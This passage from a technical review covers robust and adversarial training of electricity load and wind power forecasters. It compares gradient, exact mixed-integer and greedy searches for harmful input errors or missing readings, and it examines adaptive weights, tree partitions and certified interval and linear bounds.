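| Input errors | 429 | 756 | 517 | 802 |
| Line changes | 227 | 2,456 | 263 | 2,483 |
| Both | 385 | 600 | 394 | 609 |
| Both, with half the weight on correct data | 293 | 961 | 457 | 1,061 |

(In the printed training formula, a weight of α = 1 means ordinary training. The results labelled α = 1 behave like pure adversarial training, and the table treats them as such.)

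Training against both kinds of error cut the cost under input errors by 75% but raised the cost on correct data by 75%. On these figures, the robust forecaster has the lower average cost only if worst-case input errors occur in more than about 8.5% of hours, or about 4.9% for the half-weighted version. An operator who expects attacks to be rare would need another reason to accept the extra cost, such as a strong aversion to blackouts.

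Adversarial training with the squared error helped against input errors but not against line changes. Its cost on correct data was more than twice the ordinary model's. Part of that increase may come from the loss function rather than from robustness, but the comparison can't separate the two because it includes no ordinary forecaster trained only on squared error.

Training against input errors also protected well against line changes, but training against line changes did not protect well against input errors. The smaller experiment, with 1,000 examples, had suggested the opposite, as training against line changes protected well against small input errors. Xu attributes the reversal to the larger input errors in the second experiment, which produced gradients about eight times as large as those from line changes and so dominated the training.

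### Certifying the cost exactly

An exact check has to find the input error that makes the scheduling cost highest. The big-M encoding represents the network in a mixed-integer program, but the scheduling problems are harder to include because they minimise cost while the check maximises it. In a redispatch problem with a load of 60 GW, scheduled generation g and a cost of c per gigawatt shed, the operator sheds the smallest amount r that satisfies r ≥ 60 − g and r ≥ 0. If the program maximised the cost under only these two constraints, r could grow without limit. The program must also restrict r to the amount a cost-minimising operator would choose.

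The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions do this. They assign each inequality a price, λ₁ or λ₂, that can't be negative, and require

- λ₁ + λ₂ = c
- λ₁·(r − 60 + g) = 0
- λ₂·r = 0.

Since c is positive, at least one price is positive, and the corresponding inequality must then hold with equality. So r is either 60 − g or 0, whichever is larger. The products are not linear, but a 0-1 variable φ₁ can replace the first one:

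- λ₁ ≤ M·φ₁
- r − 60 + g ≤ M·(1 − φ₁).

If φ₁ = 0, the price is zero, and if φ₁ = 1, the inequality holds with equality. The other product and each additional inequality in a scheduling problem need their own 0-1 variables.

In the study's grid, about 30 of the 150 constraints are equalities, and the other 120 or so each add a 0-1 variable. The network adds up to 514 more, including 14 for the ReLU units that keep the forecast loads from being negative. Each example needs only one program, because the cost is linear and only its maximum matters.

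Xu and colleagues set M to 100,000 "by experience". As with the limits on ReLU units, a value that is too small can exclude the worst case, and one that is too large weakens the relaxation. The researchers ran the solver's perturbations through the actual forecasting and scheduling steps and got the same costs. This confirms that the perturbations are as harmful as the solver calculated, but M could still have excluded worse ones.

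The check also doesn't cover line changes. Susceptance would then be an unknown multiplied by the voltage angles, which are already unknowns in the scheduling problem, so the constraints would no longer be linear.

### How far gradient search falls short

The researchers ran the exact check, with input errors of up to 0.005 and 0.01, on only 15 examples because it required so much computation. The exact perturbations raised the cost more than a 30-step gradient search did. The paper shows the costs only in a bar chart, without numerical values, and gives no solving times. In the thesis, Xu concludes that the exact attack is too complex to use in training.

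Adversarial training also lowered the cost under the exact attack. This matters more than the gap because it suggests that the forecasters became robust, not just hard to attack with gradient search. The evidence covers only 15 examples and errors at most half as large as those used in training.

Gradient search found much worse cases than random sampling. In the smaller experiment, random line changes of up to 10% raised the ordinary forecaster's cost from 202 to 397, while a seven-step search raised it to 2,044. A developer who tests a model only with random errors could therefore underestimate the worst-case cost several times over.

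In *Deep Learning for Two-Stage Robust Integer Optimization*, Dumouchelle, Julien and colleagues (2024) study plans that people make before an uncertain event and adjust afterwards. They train a small ReLU network to predict the cost of the adjustment, then look for the event that makes the predicted cost highest. This is the same kind of inner problem as in adversarial training of forecasters. They solved it either as a mixed-integer program with Gurobi or with Ipopt, a gradient-based solver, which they limited to 50 iterations.

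In the knapsack problems, which involve choosing items for a limited capacity, Ipopt led to the lower median error in 23 of 28 groups. A heuristic can do better because the errors measure the quality of the final plan, and the network only approximates the true cost. Maximising the network's output exactly therefore doesn't necessarily find the most harmful event.

Exact search was more useful where a missed event could make a plan impossible to carry out. In facility location problems, plans made with the exact solver were feasible in 89% of cases, compared with about 80% for Ipopt. For the largest problems, with 20 facilities and 50 customers, 93% of the exact solver's plans were feasible and 67% of Ipopt's. The exact version took 37 seconds on average for these problems and Ipopt took 72, so gradient search wasn't always faster. These comparisons cover complete plans and don't measure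 the gap between the two methods in each inner problem, but they suggest that exactness matters most when one missed event causes a failure rather than a slightly higher cost.

Recent work on time series suggests that the search may also be too pessimistic. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* observes that existing attacks perturb each input sample independently, but consecutive forecasts share most of their measurements. An hourly forecaster that reads the past 24 hours uses the 9 o'clock reading in 24 successive forecasts, and independent searches can give that reading 24 different errors. An attacker who alters the stored reading once can't do this. Training against independent errors therefore guards against errors that such an attacker couldn't produce, and the forecaster may lose accuracy on correct data for no benefit.

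### Why missing features need a different search

A missing-feature indicator is either 0 or 1, so it can't be changed in small steps. The network has a gradient with respect to α if fractional values are allowed, but that gradient can misidentify which feature would be most harmful to lose. In the worked example with two features, the forecast with complete data is 0.9 and the target is 1. Based on the gradient at that point, losing x₁ would lower the forecast by 0.6 and losing x₂ would lower it by 0.8, so removing x₂ looks more harmful, with a predicted loss of 0.81.

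When x₂ is missing, the first hidden unit actually switches on and raises the forecast to 1.5, giving a loss of only 0.25. The worst case is a missing x₁, which gives a loss of 0.49. The gradient is unreliable here because it is accurate only for small changes, and a missing feature is a large change.

Searching over fractional values and rounding at the end doesn't solve the problem. In this example, the most harmful fractional pattern is the linear relaxation's, with both features half missing, so rounding gives no reason to choose one feature over the other. The pattern's loss also exceeds the true worst case, so it can't serve as a lower bound on it. A reliable lower bound requires running the network on patterns in which each feature is either present or missing.

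## Greedy search and adaptation for missing inputs

Stratigakos and Andrianesis search for harmful missing-feature patterns by running the forecaster on whole patterns, so they need neither a solver nor a gradient with respect to α. Their search removes one feature at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal harms the forecast most. They also let the forecaster use different weights for different patterns, because the operator's software can always detect which features are missing. They test both ideas on wind power in *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions*.

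### Removing one feature at a time

With the weights fixed, the greedy search works on a batch of examples as follows:

1. Start with every feature present and compute the average loss.
2. For each feature that is still present, compute the average loss if it went missing too.
3. Remove the feature that gives the highest loss, unless every removal would lower the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until γ features are gone or step 3 removes nothing.

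A gradient step then updates the weights using the resulting pattern, as in the earlier training loop. Training starts from weights fitted to complete data. It stops after 1,000 iterations, or sooner if the worst loss that the same search finds on separate validation data has not improved for 20 iterations.

With 24 features, the greedy search computes at most 24 + 23 + … + 1 = 300 average losses, while an exhaustive search would compute one for each of the 16.8 million patterns of missing features. With a budget of 3, the greedy search computes 69 and the exhaustive search 2,325. An ordinary training step takes about as long as three forward passes, so adding 300 forward passes makes the step about 100 times as long. A seven-step gradient search makes it about eight times as long.

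That is still manageable for a small network. Stratigakos and Andrianesis use four hidden layers of 50 units, so one run of the network takes about 8,800 multiplications. Half a year of 15-minute data, minus the part they set aside for validation, contains about 14,900 examples. At a billion multiplications per second, the searches for one pass over these examples take about 40 seconds.

Greedy search also handles the shared pattern, which was difficult for the mixed-integer program to handle. It computes the average loss over the batch directly, so it doesn't matter that one pattern raises some forecasts and lowers others. In the earlier data set of two examples, greedy search with a budget of one tries removing each input in turn, so it finds the worst common pattern. With larger budgets, it can miss the worst case.

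### How the search can miss the worst case

One example is the forecaster f = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3x₃ with x = (1, 1, 1), y = 1.3 and γ = 2, where zero replaces any missing value. When no input is negative, f is a ReLU network, because max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

| Missing features | Forecast | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.3 | 0 |
| x₁ or x₂ | 1.3 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| x₃ and one of the others | 1.0 | 0.09 |
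| x₁ and x₂ | 0.3 | 1 |

Removing either x₁ or x₂ alone does not increase the loss, because the other takes its place. Greedy search therefore removes x₃ first, and the loss stays at 0.09 whichever feature it removes next. Removing x₁ and x₂ instead would give a loss of 1. If the weight on x₃ were 0.01 instead of 0.3 and the target were 1.01, greedy search would find a loss of 0.0001, while the true worst case would still be 1. Greedy search is therefore not guaranteed to find any fixed share of the worst-case loss. Nearby wind plants have similar output, so a forecaster could well learn to use one plant's reading as a backup for another's.

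Greedy search can fail on a linear forecaster too. Suppose a forecast is right, losing feature A would raise it by 3 MW, and losing B or C would each lower it by 2 MW. With a budget of two removals, the search removes A, for a squared loss of 9. Removing B or C as well would cut the loss to 1, so the search stops. Removing B and C instead gives an error of 4 MW and a loss of 16. Sorting the shifts by size, which finds the lowest and highest forecasts of a linear model, would have found this pattern. For a single example, running the greedy search once to raise the forecast and once to lower it also fixes the problem, but that option isn't available when many examples share one pattern.

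Greedy search may find a missed worst case later in training because the weights change. Suppose the first forecaster is a·max(x₁, x₂) + b·x₃, starting with a = 1 and b = 0.3, and training takes gradient steps of size 0.1 on the pattern that greedy search finds. The first four steps raise a to about 1.18 and leave b unchanged, so the true worst-case loss stays at 1. The forecast is then 0.18 too high with complete data and 0.12 too low without x₃. Removing x₁ alone keeps the error at 0.18, which is larger than the error from removing x₃, so the search removes x₁ first, then x₂, and finds the worst case.

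This recovery depends on the printed algorithm accepting a removal that leaves the loss unchanged, although Stratigakos and Andrianesis write that the search ends when the loss stops increasing. If the algorithm required an increase, it would stop before removing x₁.

If each plant's three readings always go missing together, the greedy search is unnecessary, because trying all 256 patterns takes fewer evaluations than running a full one, which takes 300.

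### Weights that change with the missing features

Even with a perfect search, accuracy is limited because one set of weights has to serve every pattern of missing inputs. Suppose three sensors always agree, their common reading is the quantity to forecast, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the readings. Up to two sensors may be missing, and a missing reading counts as zero. To minimize the worst-case error, each sensor gets a weight of 1/2. The forecast is then 50% too high when all three sensors work and 50% too low when only one does.

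Linear adaptation replaces the fixed weights w with

w + Dα,

where the entry of the matrix D in row z and column j is the amount to add to the weight on feature z when feature j is missing. In the example, let each sensor have a weight of 2/7, and add 2/7 to the weights of the remaining sensors for each one that goes missing. The forecast is 6/7 of the true value with three sensors, 8/7 with two and 6/7 with one, so the largest error falls from 50% to 14%. No linear rule can remove the error entirely. The correct weights are 1/3 with three sensors, 1/2 with two and 1 with one, and these numbers are not evenly spaced.

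The idea comes from outside energy forecasting. *Adaptive Optimization for Prediction with Missing Data* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, 2024) orders linear models by how freely their weights may depend on which features are missing. The table gives the number of coefficients each model has for d features.

| Dependence on the missing pattern | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| none | d |
| linear | d + d² |
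| polynomial of order t | on the order of dᵗ⁺¹ |
| separate weights for every pattern | d·2ᵈ |

More freedom allows a closer fit but requires more data. For example, a second-order polynomial lets a weight rise when only one of two features is missing and fall when both are.

Bertsimas and colleagues also show that adapting only the constant term is equivalent to choosing replacement values. If the constant changes by bⱼ when feature j is missing, the forecast is the same as if the missing value were replaced with cⱼ = bⱼ/wⱼ, as long as the weight wⱼ isn't zero. These replacement values are chosen during training to make the forecast accurate, whereas the usual replacement, the feature's average, is calculated without considering the forecast.

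For the linear wind forecaster, adaptation adds about 600 corrections to 26 weights. In the neural version, Stratigakos and Andrianesis correct the weights of every layer but apply the same corrections to all units in a layer. This limits the number of corrections to about 5,500, in addition to 9,000 ordinary weights and constants. Separate corrections for every unit would have numbered more than 200,000.

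Adaptation also makes an exact adversary harder to build, because the program would contain products of missing-feature variables and hidden-unit outputs. With 24 variables and 200 hidden units, there are 4,800 products, each needing its own linear constraints. Greedy search is unaffected, because it computes the corrected weights for one pattern at a time.

Corrections can give bad forecasts on patterns outside the set used in training. *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a production plan that depends on renewable output. A plan that adjusts to the output earns 3, compared with 2 for a fixed plan, but it requires negative production if output falls further than assumed. A forecaster trained for a budget of three missing features could similarly add up corrections that make no sense when ten are missing. The wind experiment avoids this by allowing all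 24 measurements to fail.

This kind of adaptation isn't possible for bounded errors. Software can detect a missing reading, but it can't determine how far a received reading is from the true value, so it can't choose the matching weights.

### Splitting the uncertainty set with a tree

The second remedy for over-caution divides the uncertainty set into subsets and fits weights to each. Stratigakos and Andrianesis build the subsets with a decision tree whose questions have the form "is feature j missing?". They fit two sets of weights to each subset:

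- **Optimistic weights** come from ordinary training on the mildest pattern in the subset, in which only the features that define the subset as missing are absent.
- **Adversarial weights** come from training against the worst patterns in the subset that greedy search can find.

The loss with the optimistic weights is a lower bound, and the loss with the adversarial weights is an upper bound. The relative gap is the upper bound minus the lower bound, divided by the lower bound. A large gap means that the patterns in the subset are too different for one set of weights to work well for all of them.

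The tree grows as follows:

1. Choose the subset with the largest relative gap.
2. Using its optimistic weights, find the single feature whose loss does the most damage. This is the first round of the greedy search.
3. Split the subset into the patterns in which that feature is present and those in which it is missing.
4. Where the feature is present, keep the optimistic weights and train new adversarial ones. Where it is missing, keep the adversarial weights and train new optimistic ones.
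5. Stop when there are Q subsets or when every gap is below a chosen threshold.

When forecasting, the software finds the subset that contains the current pattern of missing inputs. It applies the optimistic weights if that pattern is the mildest in the subset and the adversarial weights otherwise. With complete data, the forecaster therefore uses its ordinary weights and, unlike Xu and Teng's load forecaster, loses no accuracy.

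In the three-sensor example, splitting on sensor 1 lets the forecaster rely on that sensor alone whenever it works. If only sensor 1 is missing, the new optimistic weights of 1/2 on the other two sensors give exact forecasts. If a second sensor is also missing, the forecaster falls back on the original adversarial weights, and its forecast is still 50% too low. Splitting again on sensor 2 removes this error, so three subsets are enough for perfect forecasts. Real sensors disagree slightly, though, so a forecaster that relies on one of them loses the benefit of averaging.

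In the wind data, the first two splits of the linear model for 15-minute forecasts separate the patterns in much the same way. The losses in the table are average squared errors multiplied by 100.

| Patterns in the subset | Optimistic loss | Adversarial loss | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.08 | 5.05 | 61.21 |
| Target plant's latest reading present | 0.08 | 0.28 | 2.40 |
| Target plant's latest reading missing | 0.14 | 4.71 | 32.42 |
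| Target's missing, a close neighbour's present | 0.14 | 0.52 | 2.71 |
| Both missing | 0.19 | 4.71 | 23.26 |

Stratigakos and Andrianesis label the gaps as percentages, but they are ratios. The first is (5.05 − 0.08)/0.08, or about 62, so the adversarial loss is more than 60 times the optimistic one, not 61% higher. In the text, they also give the second row's gap as 0.28%, but 0.28 is that row's adversarial loss. Under the printed algorithm, the third row should have kept the first row's adversarial loss of 5.05, and they don't explain why it is 4.71.

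The pattern is clear despite these slips. If the target plant's latest reading arrives, the forecaster's squared error is only about 3.5 times the optimistic level even when all the other readings are missing. If that reading is missing, a neighbouring plant's latest reading largely replaces it. Later splits for this horizon all use readings from the target plant or nearby ones, and all occur within subsets where a feature is already missing.

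Greedy search can miss the worst pattern, so the adversarial loss is not a certified upper bound. If the search does miss it, the true worst-case loss is higher than the computed one, and the tree could leave a subset unsplit because its gap looks small. In the first counterexample above, the most damaging single feature is x₃, so the first split would be on x₃ even though the danger comes from losing x₁ and x₂ together.

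### Retraining as the alternative

Retraining fits a separate model for each combination of missing features, using only the features that remain. With 24 features, that requires 16.8 million models. *Towards resilient energy forecasting*, an earlier paper on robust linear regression, rejects retraining for large feature sets because the number of models grows exponentially with the number of features. A tree with ten subsets needs ten ordinary and ten adversarial training runs for each plant and forecast horizon.

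*Missing Data in Wind Farm Time Series* (Tawn, Browell and Dinwoodie, 2020) provides good evidence for retraining in wind forecasting. The study used a linear model to forecast the output of ten UK wind farms 2.5 hours ahead, with some of the inputs removed. Retraining the model without those inputs gave consistently lower errors than estimating the missing values from the remaining inputs by regression. Losing the most recent reading increased errors the most, as in the tree above. Adding more farms to the model improved forecasts for a farm with missing data.

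Tawn and colleagues also found their linear models quick enough to retrain whenever an input went missing, which weakens the claim that retraining is impractical. Fitting a linear model with a squared loss and 26 weights only requires solving 26 equations in 26 unknowns. The software can compute the coefficients of these equations once from the archive and delete the rows and columns of the missing features as needed, so it does not have to prepare 16.8 million models in advance. Retraining is still impractical for a neural network, which takes far longer to train.

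Bertsimas and colleagues had less success with partitions. On data sets assembled from public repositories, the partitioned model was often the worst of their adaptive variants, while linear adaptation and an adaptive constant did best. They trained on records that already contained gaps, so the model for each subset could be trained only on examples whose gaps matched that subset. Stratigakos and Andrianesis start from complete records and blank out features as required, so they can train the model for every subset on all the examples. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, although Bertsimas and colleagues also minimise the average loss, whereas Stratigakos and Andrianesis minimise the worst-case loss.

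A model trained on complete records can't learn anything from the fact that a reading is missing. Tawn and colleagues studied two years of data from 30 European wind farms and found signs that readings do not go missing at random. Operators tend to schedule maintenance for calm periods, and grid operators may be more likely to restrict a farm when it is near full output. An indicator that a reading was missing helped to predict output in 61% of the forecasts, averaged over all variables. Adaptive models that learn from real gaps can use this information. Bertsimas and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 10% on synthetic data and 2% on real data when values were not missing at random, and little difference between methods when they were.

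Developers can fill gaps in their archived data before training. Tawn and colleagues removed 11.65% of their training data in realistic patterns. Discarding the incomplete rows then raised the forecast error by 19%, while filling the gaps with averages raised it by 1.27%.

### The wind power experiment

The eight plants are in northern New York State and have a combined capacity of about 1,127 MW. Stratigakos and Andrianesis train on half of the 2018 data, test on the other half, and report results for one 100 MW plant. They give each model the 24 recent measurements and a weather-based production forecast issued six hours earlier, and assume that the forecast always arrives.

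With no data missing, the root-mean-square errors were as follows. Persistence is the simple forecast that output will stay at its last measured value.

| Horizon | Persistence | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.51% | 2.58% | 2.76% |
| 1 hour | 9.91% | 7.97% | 8.29% |
| 2 hours | 15.51% | 12.12% | 11.69% |
| 4 hours | 23.83% | 16.73% | 14.74% |

They then simulated random gaps in each plant's data during the test period. Two probabilities control the gaps, the chance that a reporting plant stops reporting and the chance that a gap continues for another 15 minutes. They set the first to 5%, 10% or 20% and the second to 0%, 80% or 90%, which makes nine combinations. Depending on the second probability, the average gap lasts 15 minutes, 75 minutes or 2.5 hours.

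Imputation, which filled each gap with the last measured value, worked best when single readings were missing. Its error stayed close to the error with complete data, and the robust models with ten learned subsets were only slightly worse. For longer gaps, imputation became considerably worse, and the models with learned subsets did best, whether linear or neural. This is expected, since a reading from 15 minutes ago is a much better guess at the current value than one from several hours ago.

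Gaps are much more frequent in the harder settings than in real data. Tawn and colleagues found that real gaps lasted 3.0 hours on average, close to the longest simulated average, but were 48 hours apart. In the simulation, a plant reports for an average of only 1.25 to 5 hours between gaps. In the hardest case, each reading is missing two-thirds of the time, whereas the median real farm lacked 2.7% of its power data. The benefit averaged over a real year would therefore be much smaller than the simulated results suggest. However, real gaps can last up to 29 days, which makes filling with the last value worse than in the simulation.

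The hardest case shows the effect of the number of subsets on the adaptive linear model's error for 15-minute forecasts.

| Learned subsets | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.06% |
| 2 | 13.03% |
| 5 | 10.54% |
| 10 | 8.14% |
| 20 | 7.51% |
| 50 | 7.45% |
| 100 | 7.43% |

Two subsets were enough to beat imputation. Most of the improvement came from the first ten subsets, and those after the 20th added little. This supports the view that a few missing readings cause most of the damage.

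The experiment also included a simpler, fixed partition that groups patterns by the number of missing features. It has 25 subsets, one for each number from 0 to 24, but losing the target plant's latest reading counts the same as losing a distant plant's oldest one. Five learned subsets did better than the fixed partition in the hardest case. With linear adaptation for both partitions, ten learned subsets improved on the fixed one by the following amounts, averaged over all nine combinations.

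| Horizon | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 39% | 32% |
| 1 hour | 22% | 6% |
| 2 hours | 8% | 4% |
| 4 hours | 7% | 4% |

These gains can't be credited to the tree alone, because Stratigakos and Andrianesis trained the models with fixed partitions on randomly chosen patterns of missing inputs and the models with learned partitions on patterns from the greedy search. A fairer test would have used the same kind of search for both.

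The gains shrink at longer horizons because the weather-based forecast matters more and recent measurements matter less. In the hardest case, missing data raised the error of the adaptive linear model with ten subsets by 5.56 percentage points at 15 minutes but by only 1.71 points at 4 hours. The neural network is the better model only at 2 and 4 hours, where missing measurements do the least harm. At 15 minutes and 1 hour, the linear model was usually more accurate, with or without missing data.

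Linear adaptation made less difference than the partition. Without adaptation, a single set of adversarial weights for all patterns gave almost no weight to any measurement and relied on the weather-based forecast and the constant. When the target plant's latest reading was missing, adaptation shifted weight to that forecast and to the previous readings of the target plant and its closest neighbour. Adaptation helped most in linear models with fixed partitions. The benefit became small once the tree had separated the most important patterns, and it was smaller for neural networks than for linear models.

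### Comparisons that the experiment leaves out

Stratigakos and Andrianesis do not compare greedy search with an exact adversary, so how often it misses the worst pattern is unknown. Trying all 16.8 million patterns once on a trained model would show the gap between the greedy loss and the true worst case. For the neural network and a batch of 512 examples, this takes about 76 trillion multiplications, which is 21 hours at a billion per second and far less on a graphics processor. The linear model would take a few minutes. Repeating the check at every training step would be impractical.

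They also report no training times. They call Xu and Teng's mixed-integer method potentially prohibitive, and greedy search is very likely faster with 24 features, judging by the number of network runs each method needs. But how much time it saves depends on how quickly a solver could handle their network, which nobody has measured. With Xu and Teng's six weather features, greedy search needs up to 21 evaluations and checking every pattern needs 64, so there is little reason to accept an inexact search.

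The comparison also includes no retrained model, despite the claim in the abstract that the method approaches the performance of retraining. The levelling off after 20 subsets is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it, because subsets built with the same greedy search could all share a weakness. A linear model retrained for each gap would have been a quick and demanding benchmark at the two shortest horizons.

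Repeating the last value is a weak imputation benchmark for long gaps because it ignores readings from neighbouring plants, which Tawn and colleagues used to estimate missing values. More complex methods fill each gap several times with different plausible values. Pashmchi, Benoit and Kanagawa (2026), in *Predictive uncertainty in short-term PV forecasting under missing data*, applied this to solar power and found that ignoring the uncertainty about missing values makes prediction intervals too narrow. The wind models produce a single number, so an operator cannot tell from the output that a forecast used fewer measurements than usual.

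Stratigakos announced in October 2025 that the paper had been accepted for publication. The abstract of a later conference version by Stratigakos and Andrianesis repeats the original findings but does not mention an exact comparison or training times.

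## Training on certified bounds instead of exact worst cases

Gradient search and greedy search give lower bounds on the worst-case loss. Certified training instead adjusts the weights to reduce a certified bound, which is a proven upper limit on the worst-case loss. No solver runs during training, but the bound must be quick to compute and have a gradient with respect to the weights. Bounds that meet these conditions are often far above the true worst case.

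Certified training needs only a range that contains the forecast, because the squared loss is highest at one end of any range, as in the exact method. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) proves the same result for the squared distance between the hidden features of two image classifiers. Although researchers have developed certified training mainly for classification, it can therefore use the squared loss too.

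### Interval bounds

Interval propagation, which earlier supplied the limits for the mixed-integer program, also gives a range for the forecast. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes how software can store each range as a centre and a half-width. At each layer, the software multiplies the centres by the weights and the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights.

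In the worked example with two features, this gives the same forecast range as before, 0 to 2.3, and a loss bound of 1.69. The true worst-case loss is 0.49.

Computing interval bounds takes about two forward passes. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) counts a training step on these bounds as twice the work of an ordinary step. Training Xu and Teng's 70-unit load forecaster this way for 150 epochs on 32,000 examples would take about 43 billion multiplications, or 43 seconds at a billion per second. Xu and Teng's mixed-integer programs took about 4.2 hours, even when run in parallel.

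Interval bounds are loose because they ignore how the values of different units are related. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which an input z lies between 0 and 1, and two units that are always on output 2 + z and 2 − z. Their sum is always 4, but the interval bounds on it are 3 and 5, because each unit's range is computed separately, as if z could be 1 in one unit and 0 in the other.

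This error compounds with depth because each layer multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of its weights. In digit classifiers, Xiao and colleagues found that plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable units in the third layer by 128.5%. An improved version, which cancels shared terms in units that are always on, overestimated the number by less than 0.4% in the first two layers and less than 36.8% in the third.

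### Linear bounds

Linear bounds describe how each unit depends on the inputs. For an unstable unit, the upper line comes from the linear relaxation, and the lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, because the ReLU curve never falls below such a line. Replacing each unstable unit with one of these lines gives one linear function of the inputs that the forecast can't exceed and another that it can't fall below.

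In the worked example, the upper lines are h₁ ≤ 0.5a₁ + 0.35 and h₂ ≤ 0.643a₂ + 0.321. Substituting them into the forecast gives

f ≤ 0.8 + 1.643s₁ − 0.357s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the values that reach the network. With at most one feature missing, the right-hand side is highest when x₂ is missing, at 1.786. That equals the maximum of the linear relaxation, but finding it required no solver. Larger budgets are also easy to handle, because sorting the shifts finds the worst pattern for any linear function.

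The lower bound depends on the slopes of the lower lines. Wong and Kolter's *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* gives each lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN, a method from 2018, uses a slope of 1 for units whose range is mostly positive and 0 for those whose range is mostly negative. Software can also tune the slopes. In this example, the best slopes are 1/14 for the first unit, whose range is symmetric around zero, and 1 for the second.

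| Method | Lowest forecast | Highest forecast | Bound on squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 2.3 | 1.69 |
| Linear, Wong–Kolter slopes | −0.507 | 1.786 | 2.27 |
| Linear, CROWN slopes (0 and 1) | 0.1 | 1.786 | 0.81 |
| Linear, best slopes | 0.2 | 1.786 | 0.64 |
| Exact | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.49 |

With the best slopes, the linear bounds match the linear relaxation at both ends. But linear bounds aren't always tighter than interval bounds. With the Wong–Kolter slopes, they allow a negative forecast, which this network can't produce. The software can compute both kinds of bounds and keep the tighter value at each end, which would raise the lower end to 0 and reduce the loss bound to 1.

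Each unstable unit's lines depend on its limits l and u, so loose limits in early layers loosen the final bound. The full CROWN method computes linear bounds for every hidden unit after the first layer, which takes about 33 times as many multiplications as a forward pass for Xu and Teng's network. The CROWN-IBP variant uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds only for the output, which takes about as much computation as four forward passes for a forecaster with one output.

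### Bertsimas and colleagues' upper bounds

Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, avoid computing separate limits for each layer. Their method limits the sum of the absolute input errors to ρ. For a network with one hidden layer, it bounds the highest forecast as follows:

1. Leave the units with positive output weights unchanged. Their contribution is convex in the inputs.
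2. Replace each unit with a negative output weight by its input a if it is on for the recorded features, and by 0 if it is off. The true output max(0, a) is never below either value, so the replacement can only raise the forecast.
3. Evaluate the result at the corners of the uncertainty set, where a convex function reaches its maximum. At each corner, one feature has the whole error ρ or −ρ and the others have none.

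With twelve features there are 24 corners, so the bound takes roughly 24 forward passes, and bounding the lowest forecast takes a second set of passes. In a network with one hidden layer, only units that have negative output weights and change state can make the bound loose. Deeper networks require the same replacement at each layer.

The restriction to total error matters because if each of the 12 features can be wrong by up to ε independently, the uncertainty set has 4,096 corners. Setting ρ = 12ε would cover all of these errors, but it would also allow a single feature to be wrong by 12ε, which is 60% of its range if ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For missing features, the corners are the missing patterns, and running the forecaster on each one already gives the exact worst case.

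Bertsimas and colleagues also propose a simpler estimate that does cover separate errors. For a forecaster, it adds ε times the sum of the absolute slopes to the forecast, as if the network were linear. This estimate can be too low, so it isn't a certified bound. In the earlier temperature example, the forecast is flat at 18 °C, so the estimated worst-case loss is 0, but the true value is 16 when ε = 3.

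In the classification experiments by Bertsimas and colleagues, the estimate was at least as high as the loss under gradient attack in 99% of cases for perturbations from 0.0008 to 0.01, but in only 79% for perturbations of 1. They suggest that taking a separate worst case for each class compensates for errors in the linear approximation. A forecaster with one output lacks this compensation. Their theory also assumes that the loss depends only on differences between class scores, which excludes the squared error, but bounding the forecaster's highest and lowest forecasts avoids the need for this assumption.

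They measured training speed in batches per second on 46 tabular data sets and three image data sets.

| Training method | Tabular data | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 712.6 | 473 |
| Proven upper bound, total error | 65.1 | 4.8 |
| Linear estimate, separate errors | 18.8 | 56.4 |
| Wong–Kolter bound | not tested | 12.2 |
| Gradient search | 4.5 | 3.7 |

The proven bound made training about 11 times slower on tabular data and 99 times slower on images, which have many more corners. A load forecaster has a dozen inputs, so it is closer to the tabular case. Gradient search was 158 times slower than ordinary training on the same data. The seven-step search described earlier was only eight times slower, so the slowdown here reflects the settings as well as the method.

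On tabular data, networks trained on the proven bound withstood attacks best only when perturbations were large. For perturbations below 0.1, the linear estimate and gradient search did best. Under attacks with a Euclidean size of 10, training on the bound did worse than gradient search on 3 of the 46 data sets and more than 15% better on 8. But the features were standardised, so an attack of that size could move one feature by ten standard deviations.

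### How a loose bound misdirects training

Training on a loose bound can make the forecaster worse. In the worked example, the interval bound of 1.69 comes from a forecast of 2.3, which is too high, so a gradient step with step size 0.1 lowers the output weights from 2 and 1 to about 1.82 and 0.77. But the true worst case is a forecast of 0.3, which is too low, so the step raises the true worst-case loss from 0.49 to 0.59 even though the bound falls to 1.

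After that step, the lower end of the interval, 0, sets the bound. The lower end stays at 0 for any non-negative output weights, so the bound stays at 1 even if both weights shrink to zero. A forecaster that ignores its inputs would then have the same bound as one that uses them. This is an extreme case of over-regularisation, in which training makes a model less responsive to its inputs than the real uncertainty requires. With the linear relaxation, the lower end sets the bound from the start. A step of the same size raises the second weight, and the true worst-case loss falls to 0.48.

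But tighter bounds don't always give better results in a full training run. Melis and colleagues report that interval training has consistently beaten training on tighter relaxations, and cite research that attributes this to discontinuities and harder optimisation. Interval training also changes the weights in ways that tighten the intervals.

Kaulen and colleagues found more mixed evidence when they searched automatically for better training settings on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When each pixel could change by 2/255 of its range, tuned CROWN-IBP classified 76.33% of unaltered images correctly and was provably right under any allowed change for 60.94%, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for tuned interval training. For changes of 8/255, the best certified results required CROWN-IBP to return almost entirely to interval bounds by the end of training. Tight bounds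 may therefore be most useful when the uncertainty set is small.

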